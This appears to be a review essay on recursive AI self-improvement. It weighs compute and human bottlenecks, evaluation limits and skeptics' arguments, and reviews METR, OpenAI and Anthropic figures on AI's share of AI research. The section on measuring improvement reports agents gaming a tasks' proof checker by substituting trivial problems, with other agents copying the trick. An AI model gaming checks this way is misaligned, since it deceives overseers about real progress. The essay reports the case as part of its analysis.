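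Nobody knows the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor in AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to infer it from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that decade, and the share of research budgets going to wages fell. If compute and researchers were poor substitutes, that share should have risen, because cheap compute is of little use without enough researchers. The resulting estimate is 2.58, which would mean that enough AI researchers could make up for a fixed supply of chips.

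Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption and got the opposite result. Useful experiments may have to grow as a company's main models grow, so they replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. That number depends on the company's research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its main models. If both rise tenfold, the company can run no more of these experiments than before. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on them, as people do with things they can't easily replace. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

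The data are too weak to show which of these answers is right. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments.

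The first estimate is also uncertain. It fell from above 1 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They call the two results qualitatively similar, even though the second is below 1. At 0.89, however, the ceiling would be more than 300.

Cunningham and colleagues called these findings inconclusive in September 2026 and cited no newer estimate. They suggested that companies could give research teams random amounts of labor and compute and see what each team achieves. A much cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

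### Getting more from each experiment

Better researchers may need fewer experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, ran the experiments on a single chip. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of chip time. The baseline for each task was the best attempt by a human expert. The 24 experts worked with the same coding agent under the same limits.

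A model has a compute multiplier of 2 if it needs 20 hours to reach a score that the expert needs 40 hours to reach. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

In the production function, this multiplier raises the effective value of $K$. With an elasticity of 0.5 the ceiling is $2K$, so a multiplier of 2.3 would raise it from 2 to 4.6. Even with a fixed number of chips, the ceiling would keep rising as long as models got better at choosing experiments.

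However, Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks for their quick feedback and easily checked results. Experiments on one chip may also be poor evidence of what happens in a huge training run. And although models are reaching expert-level results with less and less compute, the quality of their final results, measured against the experts', has doubled at a steady rate, about every 14.6 months.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also suggests that compute is not yet the main limit for some agents. When OpenAI's Codex repeated a set of research projects on much more powerful chips, its average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The agent's weakness was its experimental design. This result shows only that extra compute doesn't help an agent that designs experiments poorly, and a better agent might run short of compute much sooner.

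Training could run short of compute too, since some new methods work best in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. Once $A$ exceeds $T$, better algorithms add nothing until the company can afford a larger training run.

Scarce compute is the most convincing objection to a long software-only explosion. It allows a period of acceleration but limits how far software improvements can carry it. The 2026 results weaken this objection but don't refute it, because they show that AI can save compute on small experiments, while the dispute is mostly about large ones.

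### Too many researchers at once

Even with plenty of compute, a company might be unable to use all its AI researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

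Trammell argues that the number of researchers who can usefully work at once depends on "parallelization technology", such as software that coordinates teams of agents. If this technology improves as fast as the AI workforce grows, it doesn't hold research back. If it improves more slowly, it could delay an explosion. If it improves slowly enough, automation would raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

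AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than people in some ways, since they can share code and records without years of training. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

### Work that still needs people

If people still do half the work on a research project at their usual speed, the project can go at most twice as fast, however good AI becomes at the other half. In general, if a share $h$ of the work stays at human speed, the project can speed up by a factor of at most $1/h$. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

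The remaining share might include interpreting a vague goal, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives as an example of a real-world bottleneck that benchmarks miss. It might also include approving an expensive training run, which a company could reserve for people even if AI were better at it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the best reply, which is that the limit moves as AI improves. His model also lets human researchers move to the tasks that AI can't do, and lets extra work on one task partly make up for a lack of work on another. If AI labor is unlimited, the largest possible speedup in research effort is

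$$h^{-1/(1-\varepsilon)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. At zero, research needs every task in fixed proportions, and the formula reduces to $1/h$.

| Share of tasks left to people | Limit if tasks can't substitute | Limit if the elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 20% | 5 | 25 |
| 5% | 20 | 400 |

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how fast the human share might shrink. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. He assumes that AI automates shorter tasks first, and uses METR's tasks to estimate how much work is in longer ones. In his central estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. Three doublings would therefore cut a human share of 50% to about 3%, and raise the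 strict limit from 2 to about 30.

Tadepalli finds that an explosion requires two things. The human share has to shrink fast enough, and the compute needed to run AI has to fall enough that the same chips can supply more and more research labor. He scores each condition on a scale where anything above 1 is sufficient. The human share scores 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and the compute condition scores 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Both scores exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations, which he says is not the probability of an explosion. The compute score is the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, so a shortage of AI labor looks more likely to be the obstacle than a shortage of human labor.

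This result depends on the assumption that longer tasks are harder to automate. Deciding which research program to cancel might take an experienced manager an hour and still be harder to automate than a month of programming. A model that succeeds half the time may also leave people with a lot of checking. Tadepalli leaves out compute for experiments, which could still limit progress in his favorable cases.

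Tasks that still need humans limit the speedup at any given time, but they would stop an explosion permanently only if AI remained unable to do some essential work. Judgment about experiments was one of the most likely candidates for such work, and a model has now matched human experts at it in TasteVal. But the experts and models all worked on problems that someone else had chosen, so TasteVal doesn't show whether AI can decide which problems are worth solving.

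### Measuring improvement

An AI system that proposes changes to itself or its successor needs a way to tell which changes help. *From AGI to ASI* calls this the evaluation problem. Models quickly reach top scores on existing tests, and they can score well by exploiting flaws in them. The problem gets worse once systems exceed human ability, because people can no longer judge the answers directly or compare them with their own.

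In one case it describes, a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents then used the trick on unsolved problems. Some agents pointed out the cheating and tried to alert the organizers, but they had no power to stop it. A loop that selected agents by their scores would have favored the agents that cheated.

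Small improvements are hard to detect even when nobody cheats. Suppose one model solves 50% of the tasks in a collection and its successor solves 51%. If they are tested on separate random samples, each model needs about 20,000 tasks for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. Using the same tasks for both would reduce this number, but a laboratory that wants to make hundreds of small improvements would still need a lot of testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it can take a long time to learn whether an algorithmic change improved a model.

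Self-improvement doesn't always require an evaluator as good as the system it evaluates. AlphaGo Zero kept improving far beyond human level because a new version only had to beat the old one, and the rules of Go determined the winner. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that contests, data compression and automatically generated problems could be used to test other superhuman systems. Success in much of AI research is also easy to measure, for example by how little compute a model needs to reach a given score.

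Proofs from 2026 show how far AI can get when its work can be checked reliably. *From AGI to ASI* mentions a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers, and a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. In TasteVal, which kept its final tests hidden and checked for cheating, an auditor flagged none of the final submissions from the current leading models.

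General ability is much harder to measure than performance on work that computers can check. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* found that automated reviewers rated papers by AI agents more highly than human reviewers did, so a system trained on those ratings might learn to write impressive papers instead of doing good research. This difficulty is therefore more likely to limit an acceleration to work that computers can check than to prevent it.

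### Chollet on intelligence and its environment

In a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", François Chollet argued that a better brain is not enough to cause an intelligence explosion. In his view, intelligence depends on the situation, and a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture. His examples are children who grow up without human culture and never acquire language, and a human brain in an octopus's body, which might not survive more than a few days. He also argued that much of human intelligence is in civilization rather than in individual brains, and he thinks the environment is now the bottleneck. Crivello reproduces Chollet's summary in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*.

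He also argued that science is already a self-improving system, since discoveries provide tools for further discoveries, but that its progress has been roughly linear despite a vast increase in effort. In AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real, but says that when one part of a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck, so the result is typically not an explosion. He thinks the growing number of scientific papers is a poor measure of progress, because it mostly reflects how many people work in science.

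In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky disputed Chollet's use of the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He pointed out that some problems occur more often than others in the real world. If a coin has landed heads 150 times and tails 75 times, a simple statistical rule predicts heads next time with a probability of about two-thirds, and the same rule can learn the bias of any other coin. The rule would be useless in a universe without patterns, but ours has them, so some methods are more general than others. Humans, unlike octopuses, can walk on the Moon even though they evolved on Earth.

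Yudkowsky also mentioned AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed human players without training on human games. This is a good answer to the claim that a system must inherit its abilities from a culture, but a weaker one to the claim about bottlenecks, because a Go program can simulate its whole environment.

Whether the evidence from science shows linear progress depends heavily on what counts as linear. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, one can call this exponential growth, or count each tripling as one discovery and call it linear. Chollet is right that keeping up the pace takes more and more people. *From AGI to ASI* cites an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. But a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips from other work, or in a little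 over a year at the current growth of effective compute. That would offset decades of growing difficulty, but only once.

*From AGI to ASI* gives a newer version of Chollet's argument, the "abstraction barrier". Current models learn mostly from concepts that people have already formed. A model trained only on writing from before Newton would probably not arrive at general relativity, however much it read. If AI has to form new concepts by observing the physical world, self-improvement may go no faster than experiments in chemistry, biology or engineering allow.

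Chollet denies that self-improvement will keep accelerating, but he doesn't deny that AI can speed up research. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are some evidence against his view, because they show that AI can go beyond what people have already worked out. But mathematics doesn't require laboratory experiments, which can slow progress in other fields. AI research falls in between, because its experiments run on computers but can still take weeks.

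### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that it rests on "undersupported growth assumptions". The hypothesis requires a long series of large gains, which Chalmers derives from his proportionality thesis. Thorstad argues that neither Chalmers nor Nick Bostrom, another leading defender of the hypothesis, overcomes the reasons to doubt it.

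It matters a great deal how long the acceleration has to last. Suppose superintelligence is ten doublings of research productivity away, and each doubling carries an independent 10% risk that some new obstacle will end the acceleration. The chance of getting through all ten is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. The 10% is made up, but there is no shortage of possible obstacles. *From AGI to ASI* lists seven:

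| Bottleneck | How it could slow progress | What could counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good new training data | Simulations and AI-generated data |
| Money and natural resources | Investment, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Income from AI and more efficient systems |
| Current methods | Large neural networks turn out not to be enough | New methods, perhaps discovered with AI's help |
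| Research difficulty | Each advance takes more effort | More AI researchers and better choice of experiments |
| Abstraction | AI can't form new concepts | Learning from direct interaction with the world |
| Evaluation | Nobody can measure further improvement | Automated tests and AI-assisted human review |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to restrictions | Economic and military competition |

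*From AGI to ASI* leaves open, as a question for research, which of these obstacles would halt progress for years and which would only slow it. It predicts that any very rapid growth will eventually become S-shaped, because finite systems always run into limits. An S-curve can still rise very far before it levels off.

*Rebooting the singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025) replies to Thorstad and other skeptics with philosophical and empirical arguments, and concludes that people should take the hypothesis more seriously. But it defends a weaker hypothesis, that there will be a period of rapid technological progress after AI becomes able to contribute to AI research. Such a period could last two years, transform the field and end long before AI was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The weaker hypothesis could therefore be true even if Thorstad is right to doubt the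 stronger one.

The empirical case for acceleration comes largely from estimates of the returns to research. Most of the central estimates are above 1, although Tadepalli also lists one of 0.83, based on computer chess. All of these estimates describe the past, so they can't show how long the returns would stay high.

In a note published by METR, two of its researchers review the possible bottlenecks and find that the evidence for each is not overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This gives skeptics a good reason not to dismiss the possibility, but it is not much evidence that the acceleration will happen, because a bottleneck that nobody has measured could still slow or stop the process.

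Rapid progress in 2026 doesn't settle the dispute either because, as *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* points out, more compute and staff can produce fast progress without any self-amplification. The faster trend in TasteVal is more relevant because it concerns AI's skill at research, but it covers less than a year, which is too short to tell a long explosion from a spurt.

### AI as normal technology

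The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology". *From AGI to ASI* summarizes this as the possibility that AI's effects will be profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and will come slowly enough for societies to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of new methods from their spread through society. A company can release a better model in a day, but a hospital that wants to use it may have to change its procedures, retrain its staff, satisfy regulators and work out who is responsible for mistakes.

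There is good evidence that AI has spread slowly so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, respondents expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three.

But self-improvement can happen inside a few AI companies, where the people who build a model can use it for research immediately. AI research could therefore accelerate for years while most hospitals and schools change little.

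Slow adoption of AI could lead to a shortage of compute, because AI companies need money for chips. If customers adopt AI slowly, revenue will be lower than expected, and investors may stop covering the rest of the cost. Public opposition can also limit data center construction directly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

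Falling computing costs make a slowdown less likely. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. This would remove cost as an obstacle to adoption, but legal and organizational obstacles would remain.

Slow adoption mainly delays the effects of better AI outside AI companies. It would prevent AI progress from accelerating only if AI companies were also slow to change how they do research, or if they ran out of money first. The AI results of 2026 are mostly inventions, so they are little evidence of how quickly society will use them. The exceptions are in software. *From AGI to ASI* mentions that AI helped translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. New methods can spread quickly in this kind of work because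 computers can check most of the result and few outsiders have to approve it.

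## How much AI research AI already does

AI has spread slowly through most of the economy but quickly through the companies that make it. Some published figures measure how much researchers use AI, others measure how many research tasks it completes, and a few measure how fast the models improve. Usage is the easiest of these to measure, but it is the weakest evidence that research is going faster.

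### Code, agent hours and spending

Anthropic reported that by May 2026 its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's shared software. The figure doesn't show who decided what the code should do, or whether staff produced more code than before. A programmer who used to write 100 lines a day could now write 20 and leave the other 80 to Claude, for the same total.

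An analysis that METR (2026) published in July starts from Anthropic's figure that its average contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labor. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so agents ran for about 25 hours in total for every eight hours a person worked. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. The ratio rose partly because more researchers now run several agents at once.

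Spending has grown even faster. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, put the median at $2,400. That would be $600,000 over 250 working days, though running the models presumably costs OpenAI less than it charges. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the top users reached $23,000 a day.

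An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to these totals as one that finds a serious bug in the same time. Spending is slightly better evidence than hours, because a company that runs coding agents gives up experiments it could have run on the same chips. But a company may encourage heavy use before it knows how much it helps.

AI does some research work that counts of merged code don't include. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where an employee of a leading AI company described using internal tools to generate about a thousand practice tasks for training future models. He could have made only a small fraction of them himself. Companies also use models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade answers, work that people once had to do.

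### From more code to more research

Eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research, because researchers also have to read, think, plan experiments and interpret the results. Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's July analysis, estimates how much the extra code could be worth. (Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions.) In his simplest model, a researcher's output is

$$V = x^{b}\,y^{1-b}$$

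where $x$ is the amount of code, $y$ is the amount of all other work, and $b$ is the share of time that the researcher spent coding before AI. Kwa sets $b$ at 0.5 and assumes that AI helps only with code. Eight times the code then multiplies output by $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8. If researchers had spent only 30% of their time coding, the answer would be about 1.9.

This treats every new line as equal in value to an old one, which is doubtful. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for each completed change, with a rough central estimate of 1.83. People also write code that they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as an elaborate dashboard for data that they could have checked in a simple table. Both effects lower the estimate:

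| Assumption about the new code | Useful code, compared with before AI | Researcher's output, compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| Every line is as useful as before | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 4.4 times | 2.1 times |
| Half of what remains is also worthless | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |

Kwa thinks the true figure is probably above 2. The last row is a guess, but not an unreasonable one, so the code figures alone can't establish that the true figure is above 2.

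Code output rose eightfold, so either extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work, or much of the new code isn't useful. If every useful line of code needed a fixed amount of other work, a researcher who used to spend half the day coding could at most double their output of both, even if coding now took no time.

A laboratory's pace of research also rises less than its researchers' productivity, because experiments need compute. Kwa cites a rough formula in which the pace is proportional to productivity to the power of 0.55 if compute stays the same. Researchers who were 2.8 times as productive would make progress about 1.8 times as fast, and they would need to be 3.5 times as productive to double the pace.

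OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own figures, because the work that agents can't yet do will increasingly limit progress. The number of experiments per researcher, a closer measure of research output than lines of code, reached a record in August 2026. But the company's compute had also grown significantly, so agents were not the only possible cause.

### Research tasks that AI completes

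OpenAI also sorts its agents' work into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. The agents' output grew in every phase between January and August 2026. Writing code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Technical help and monitoring of training runs grew notably after that, while high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the work.

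Researchers at OpenAI now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support. Attendance has also fallen at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team has stopped holding them. OpenAI knows of no other channel run by people that has taken up the questions, which suggests that researchers are getting help from AI instead.

Completed tasks are a better measure than activity. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to read records of agents' work, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent succeeded. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

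Success rates varied widely around the average. Agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Monitoring a training run mostly requires noticing when something has gone wrong. Code that serves models has to work quickly and reliably with a lot of other software, and an agent that gets one part wrong may fail the whole task.

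OpenAI's September report found that in the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. So agents can finish some of the tasks they don't complete unaided if a person helps, and a researcher who spends ten minutes correcting an agent may still save most of a day.

These figures also depend on what researchers choose to delegate. If researchers begin to trust agents with harder work, the success rate could stay the same while the agents improve. If they learn which jobs agents do badly and stop assigning those jobs, the rate could rise even if the models don't improve. The classifier may also make mistakes, and OpenAI calls its methods preliminary.

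Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its research on models. Leading research involves more than writing the code, since the leader has to decide what to do next as results come in. But a person can still choose the question, approve the compute and reject the conclusion of a project that Claude leads, so the figure doesn't mean that Anthropic has automated 26% of its research. It also doesn't mean that 26% of Anthropic's progress comes from Claude, because a few projects usually matter much more than the rest.

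### METR's time horizons

Company figures mix the ability of the models with the habits of the people who use them. METR's time horizons measure ability separately. METR gives each model many tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The curve has roughly this form:

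$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{k}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $k$ sets how steeply the chance falls. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is 50%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR also uses the same curve to find an 80% time horizon, which is always much shorter. If $k$ is 1, for example, the 80% horizon is a quarter as long.

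In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report from November, found that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Models also usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks.

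A time horizon of 27 hours means that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person 27 hours, though the model may finish much sooner. A company therefore couldn't hand over three days of work without checking the result. With $k$ at 1, the model would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of just under seven hours. Very long horizons are also hard to measure. Even after METR expanded its task set in January 2026, only 31 of the tasks would take a person eight hours or more.

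OpenAI's results suggest a much shorter horizon for everyday research. Its agents completed a little under half of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, which would put the 50% point at about three hours, or roughly a ninth of METR's highest figure. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI counts any intervention against the agent, even one it may not have needed, and uses different models, tasks and time estimates. But a gap in this direction makes sense, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and checkable answers, while a real research task may depend on a conversation from last month or on software that only two people understand.

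### Whether AI makes people faster

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial to measure how much AI helps experienced open-source developers. Sixteen developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39%), though the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

For a while this was the best evidence against claims that AI was speeding up software work. But it describes tools that are now almost two years old, and METR (2026) has since tried to repeat the experiment. From August 2025 it recruited 57 developers, 10 of them from the original trial, who together submitted more than 800 tasks. This time AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the original developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero, ranging from 38% less time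 to 9% more for the original developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

METR doesn't trust these numbers, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore tended to exclude the people and tasks that benefited most from AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred more people. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to record how long each task took.

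METR concluded that AI was probably making developers faster by early 2026, but that the trial was only very weak evidence of how much. The developers' reluctance to work without AI is also evidence that it speeds them up, though the first trial showed that people can badly misjudge AI's effect on their speed.

As experiments became harder to run, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. These answers can both be right, because someone who builds a tool in one hour instead of ten has worked ten times as fast, but if the tool wasn't worth even two hours of work, the gain in value is much smaller.

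Even the value figures may be too high. Seven respondents reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two measures. METR could review public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the lowest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. METR (2026) has criticized Anthropic's staff surveys on similar grounds, including their sample size and framing.

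### How fast the models improve

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to determine whether better models are arriving sooner, the question that matters most for self-improvement. METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

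Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and when METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

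Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He writes that one could argue from public models alone that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to the old pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out, but they cover only a short period.

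METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If the pace of progress doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would be 1.2. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast with AI as without it. This is close to the 1.8 from Kwa's calculation, but both figures are too rough for the agreement to mean much.

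The public can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything confidential, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding directly answers the skeptics, but it is also one of the conclusions for which readers most need the redacted details.

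METR's judgment is still worth taking seriously. Anthropic didn't pay for the assessment, although it supplied free use of its models, and METR disclosed awkward facts, including that a member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment is therefore good evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up and that AI is a large part of the reason, but the factor of two is only a rough estimate.

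The result also concerns tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. AI research has many such tasks, so the result is quite relevant to further self-improvement but less relevant to AI's general ability.

### Why people read the same figures differently

The workshop that Toner and colleagues describe brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society, who disagreed about where all this was going. Many expected either rapid progress to very advanced systems or slower progress that would level off. They often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works:

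- **Explosion:** AI takes over more and more of the research, and each gain in speed helps it take over the rest. A productivity gain of 20% grows to tenfold, then a hundredfold.
- **Fizzle:** AI takes over more and more of the research, but further improvements need so much effort or compute that progress levels off anyway.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI takes over some activities, such as coding, and the ones it can't do set the pace.
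- **Expanding pie:** As AI takes over old tasks, people find that progress requires new ones that AI can't yet do. Research may go very fast, but people remain central to it.

OpenAI's November figures are consistent with all four views. Someone who expects an explosion can point out that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents complete doubled in seven months. Someone who applies Amdahl's law can conclude from the 25% for serving code and the near absence of planning that agents are doing the easy parts first. On the expanding-pie view, researchers who no longer write much code will move to other work, such as directing and checking a dozen agents. Someone who expects a fizzle can accept every figure, since none of them measures how hard the next improvement will be to find.

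People can also explain away results that contradict their views. Toner and colleagues give the example of models that struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Some participants could see this as a sign of limited intelligence, while others could blame the software connecting the model to the computer and expect rapid progress once someone fixed it. Similarly, rapid automation of some tasks may be a sign that the rest will follow, or may only mean that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check.

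The two views do predict different things, though. If agents go from completing half of the tasks to completing 90% while models keep improving at the same pace, that would be hard to reconcile with an explosion. If the pace keeps rising and researchers still mostly do types of work that didn't exist two years earlier, the expanding pie is more plausible. Distinguishing between them requires figures on the agents' tasks, the researchers' work and the rate of progress over the same period, preferably from the same company.

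The workshop proposed a list of indicators for this purpose, and some now exist. METR tracks the length of tasks that models can do, and OpenAI reports the size of the tasks that researchers delegate. METR's assessment of Anthropic measures the pace of progress. Other indicators are still hard to measure, such as a model's ability to learn new skills as it works, or to do "messy" tasks, which have vague goals and depend on a lot of context or on other people.

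Toner and colleagues also arrange AI research as a ladder, which rises from engineering to running experiments, proposing experiments, and setting the direction of a research program. They knew of no benchmark for the top two rungs. TasteVal now covers part of proposing experiments by testing whether models choose good ones, but there is still little evidence of how close AI is to setting the direction. Toner and colleagues warn that evidence about the top rungs may appear only shortly before full automation.

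Nearly all of the inside evidence comes from companies that choose to release it. They may not collect the most useful figures, and they may withhold those that would help competitors or favor those that attract investors. The published numbers are therefore probably not a representative sample, though this doesn't make them false.

### Which definitions of self-improvement this meets

AI has contributed to AI research at the leading companies for years, and its contribution is now very large. If any contribution counts as self-improvement, these companies already have it. The weakest of the three claims about recursive self-improvement, that AI helps with AI research, is no longer in serious doubt.

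AI does not yet do AI research alone. According to OpenAI, people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". So Toner's condition that no humans be needed is not met. Of Cotra's three milestones, the evidence clearly rules out only supremacy, where people would have nothing left to add. Adequacy requires only that agents could keep a laboratory going without its staff, even if they did it badly. Agents might be able to do this already, but nobody has published a test of it.

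Sunehag's criterion is harder to apply because it requires each system to make comparable improvements with less work than the one before, and METR measured the pace of progress in calendar time. Human work per improvement has probably fallen at Anthropic. But if Anthropic's use of agents grew anything like OpenAI's, where the median researcher's spending on them roughly quadrupled in about three months, the agents' work may have grown faster than progress did, and the total work per improvement could have risen.

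The remaining claim is that each improvement makes the next one come faster. One would expect a doubled pace, caused mostly by AI, early in such a process, but also if coding agents had provided a single large boost that is now mostly complete. To distinguish these, METR would have to find the pace rising again, from two times the old rate to three or four, with AI still the main cause. Its current interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so even a substantial further rise could take some time to show up in the data.

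## How the definition changes forecasts

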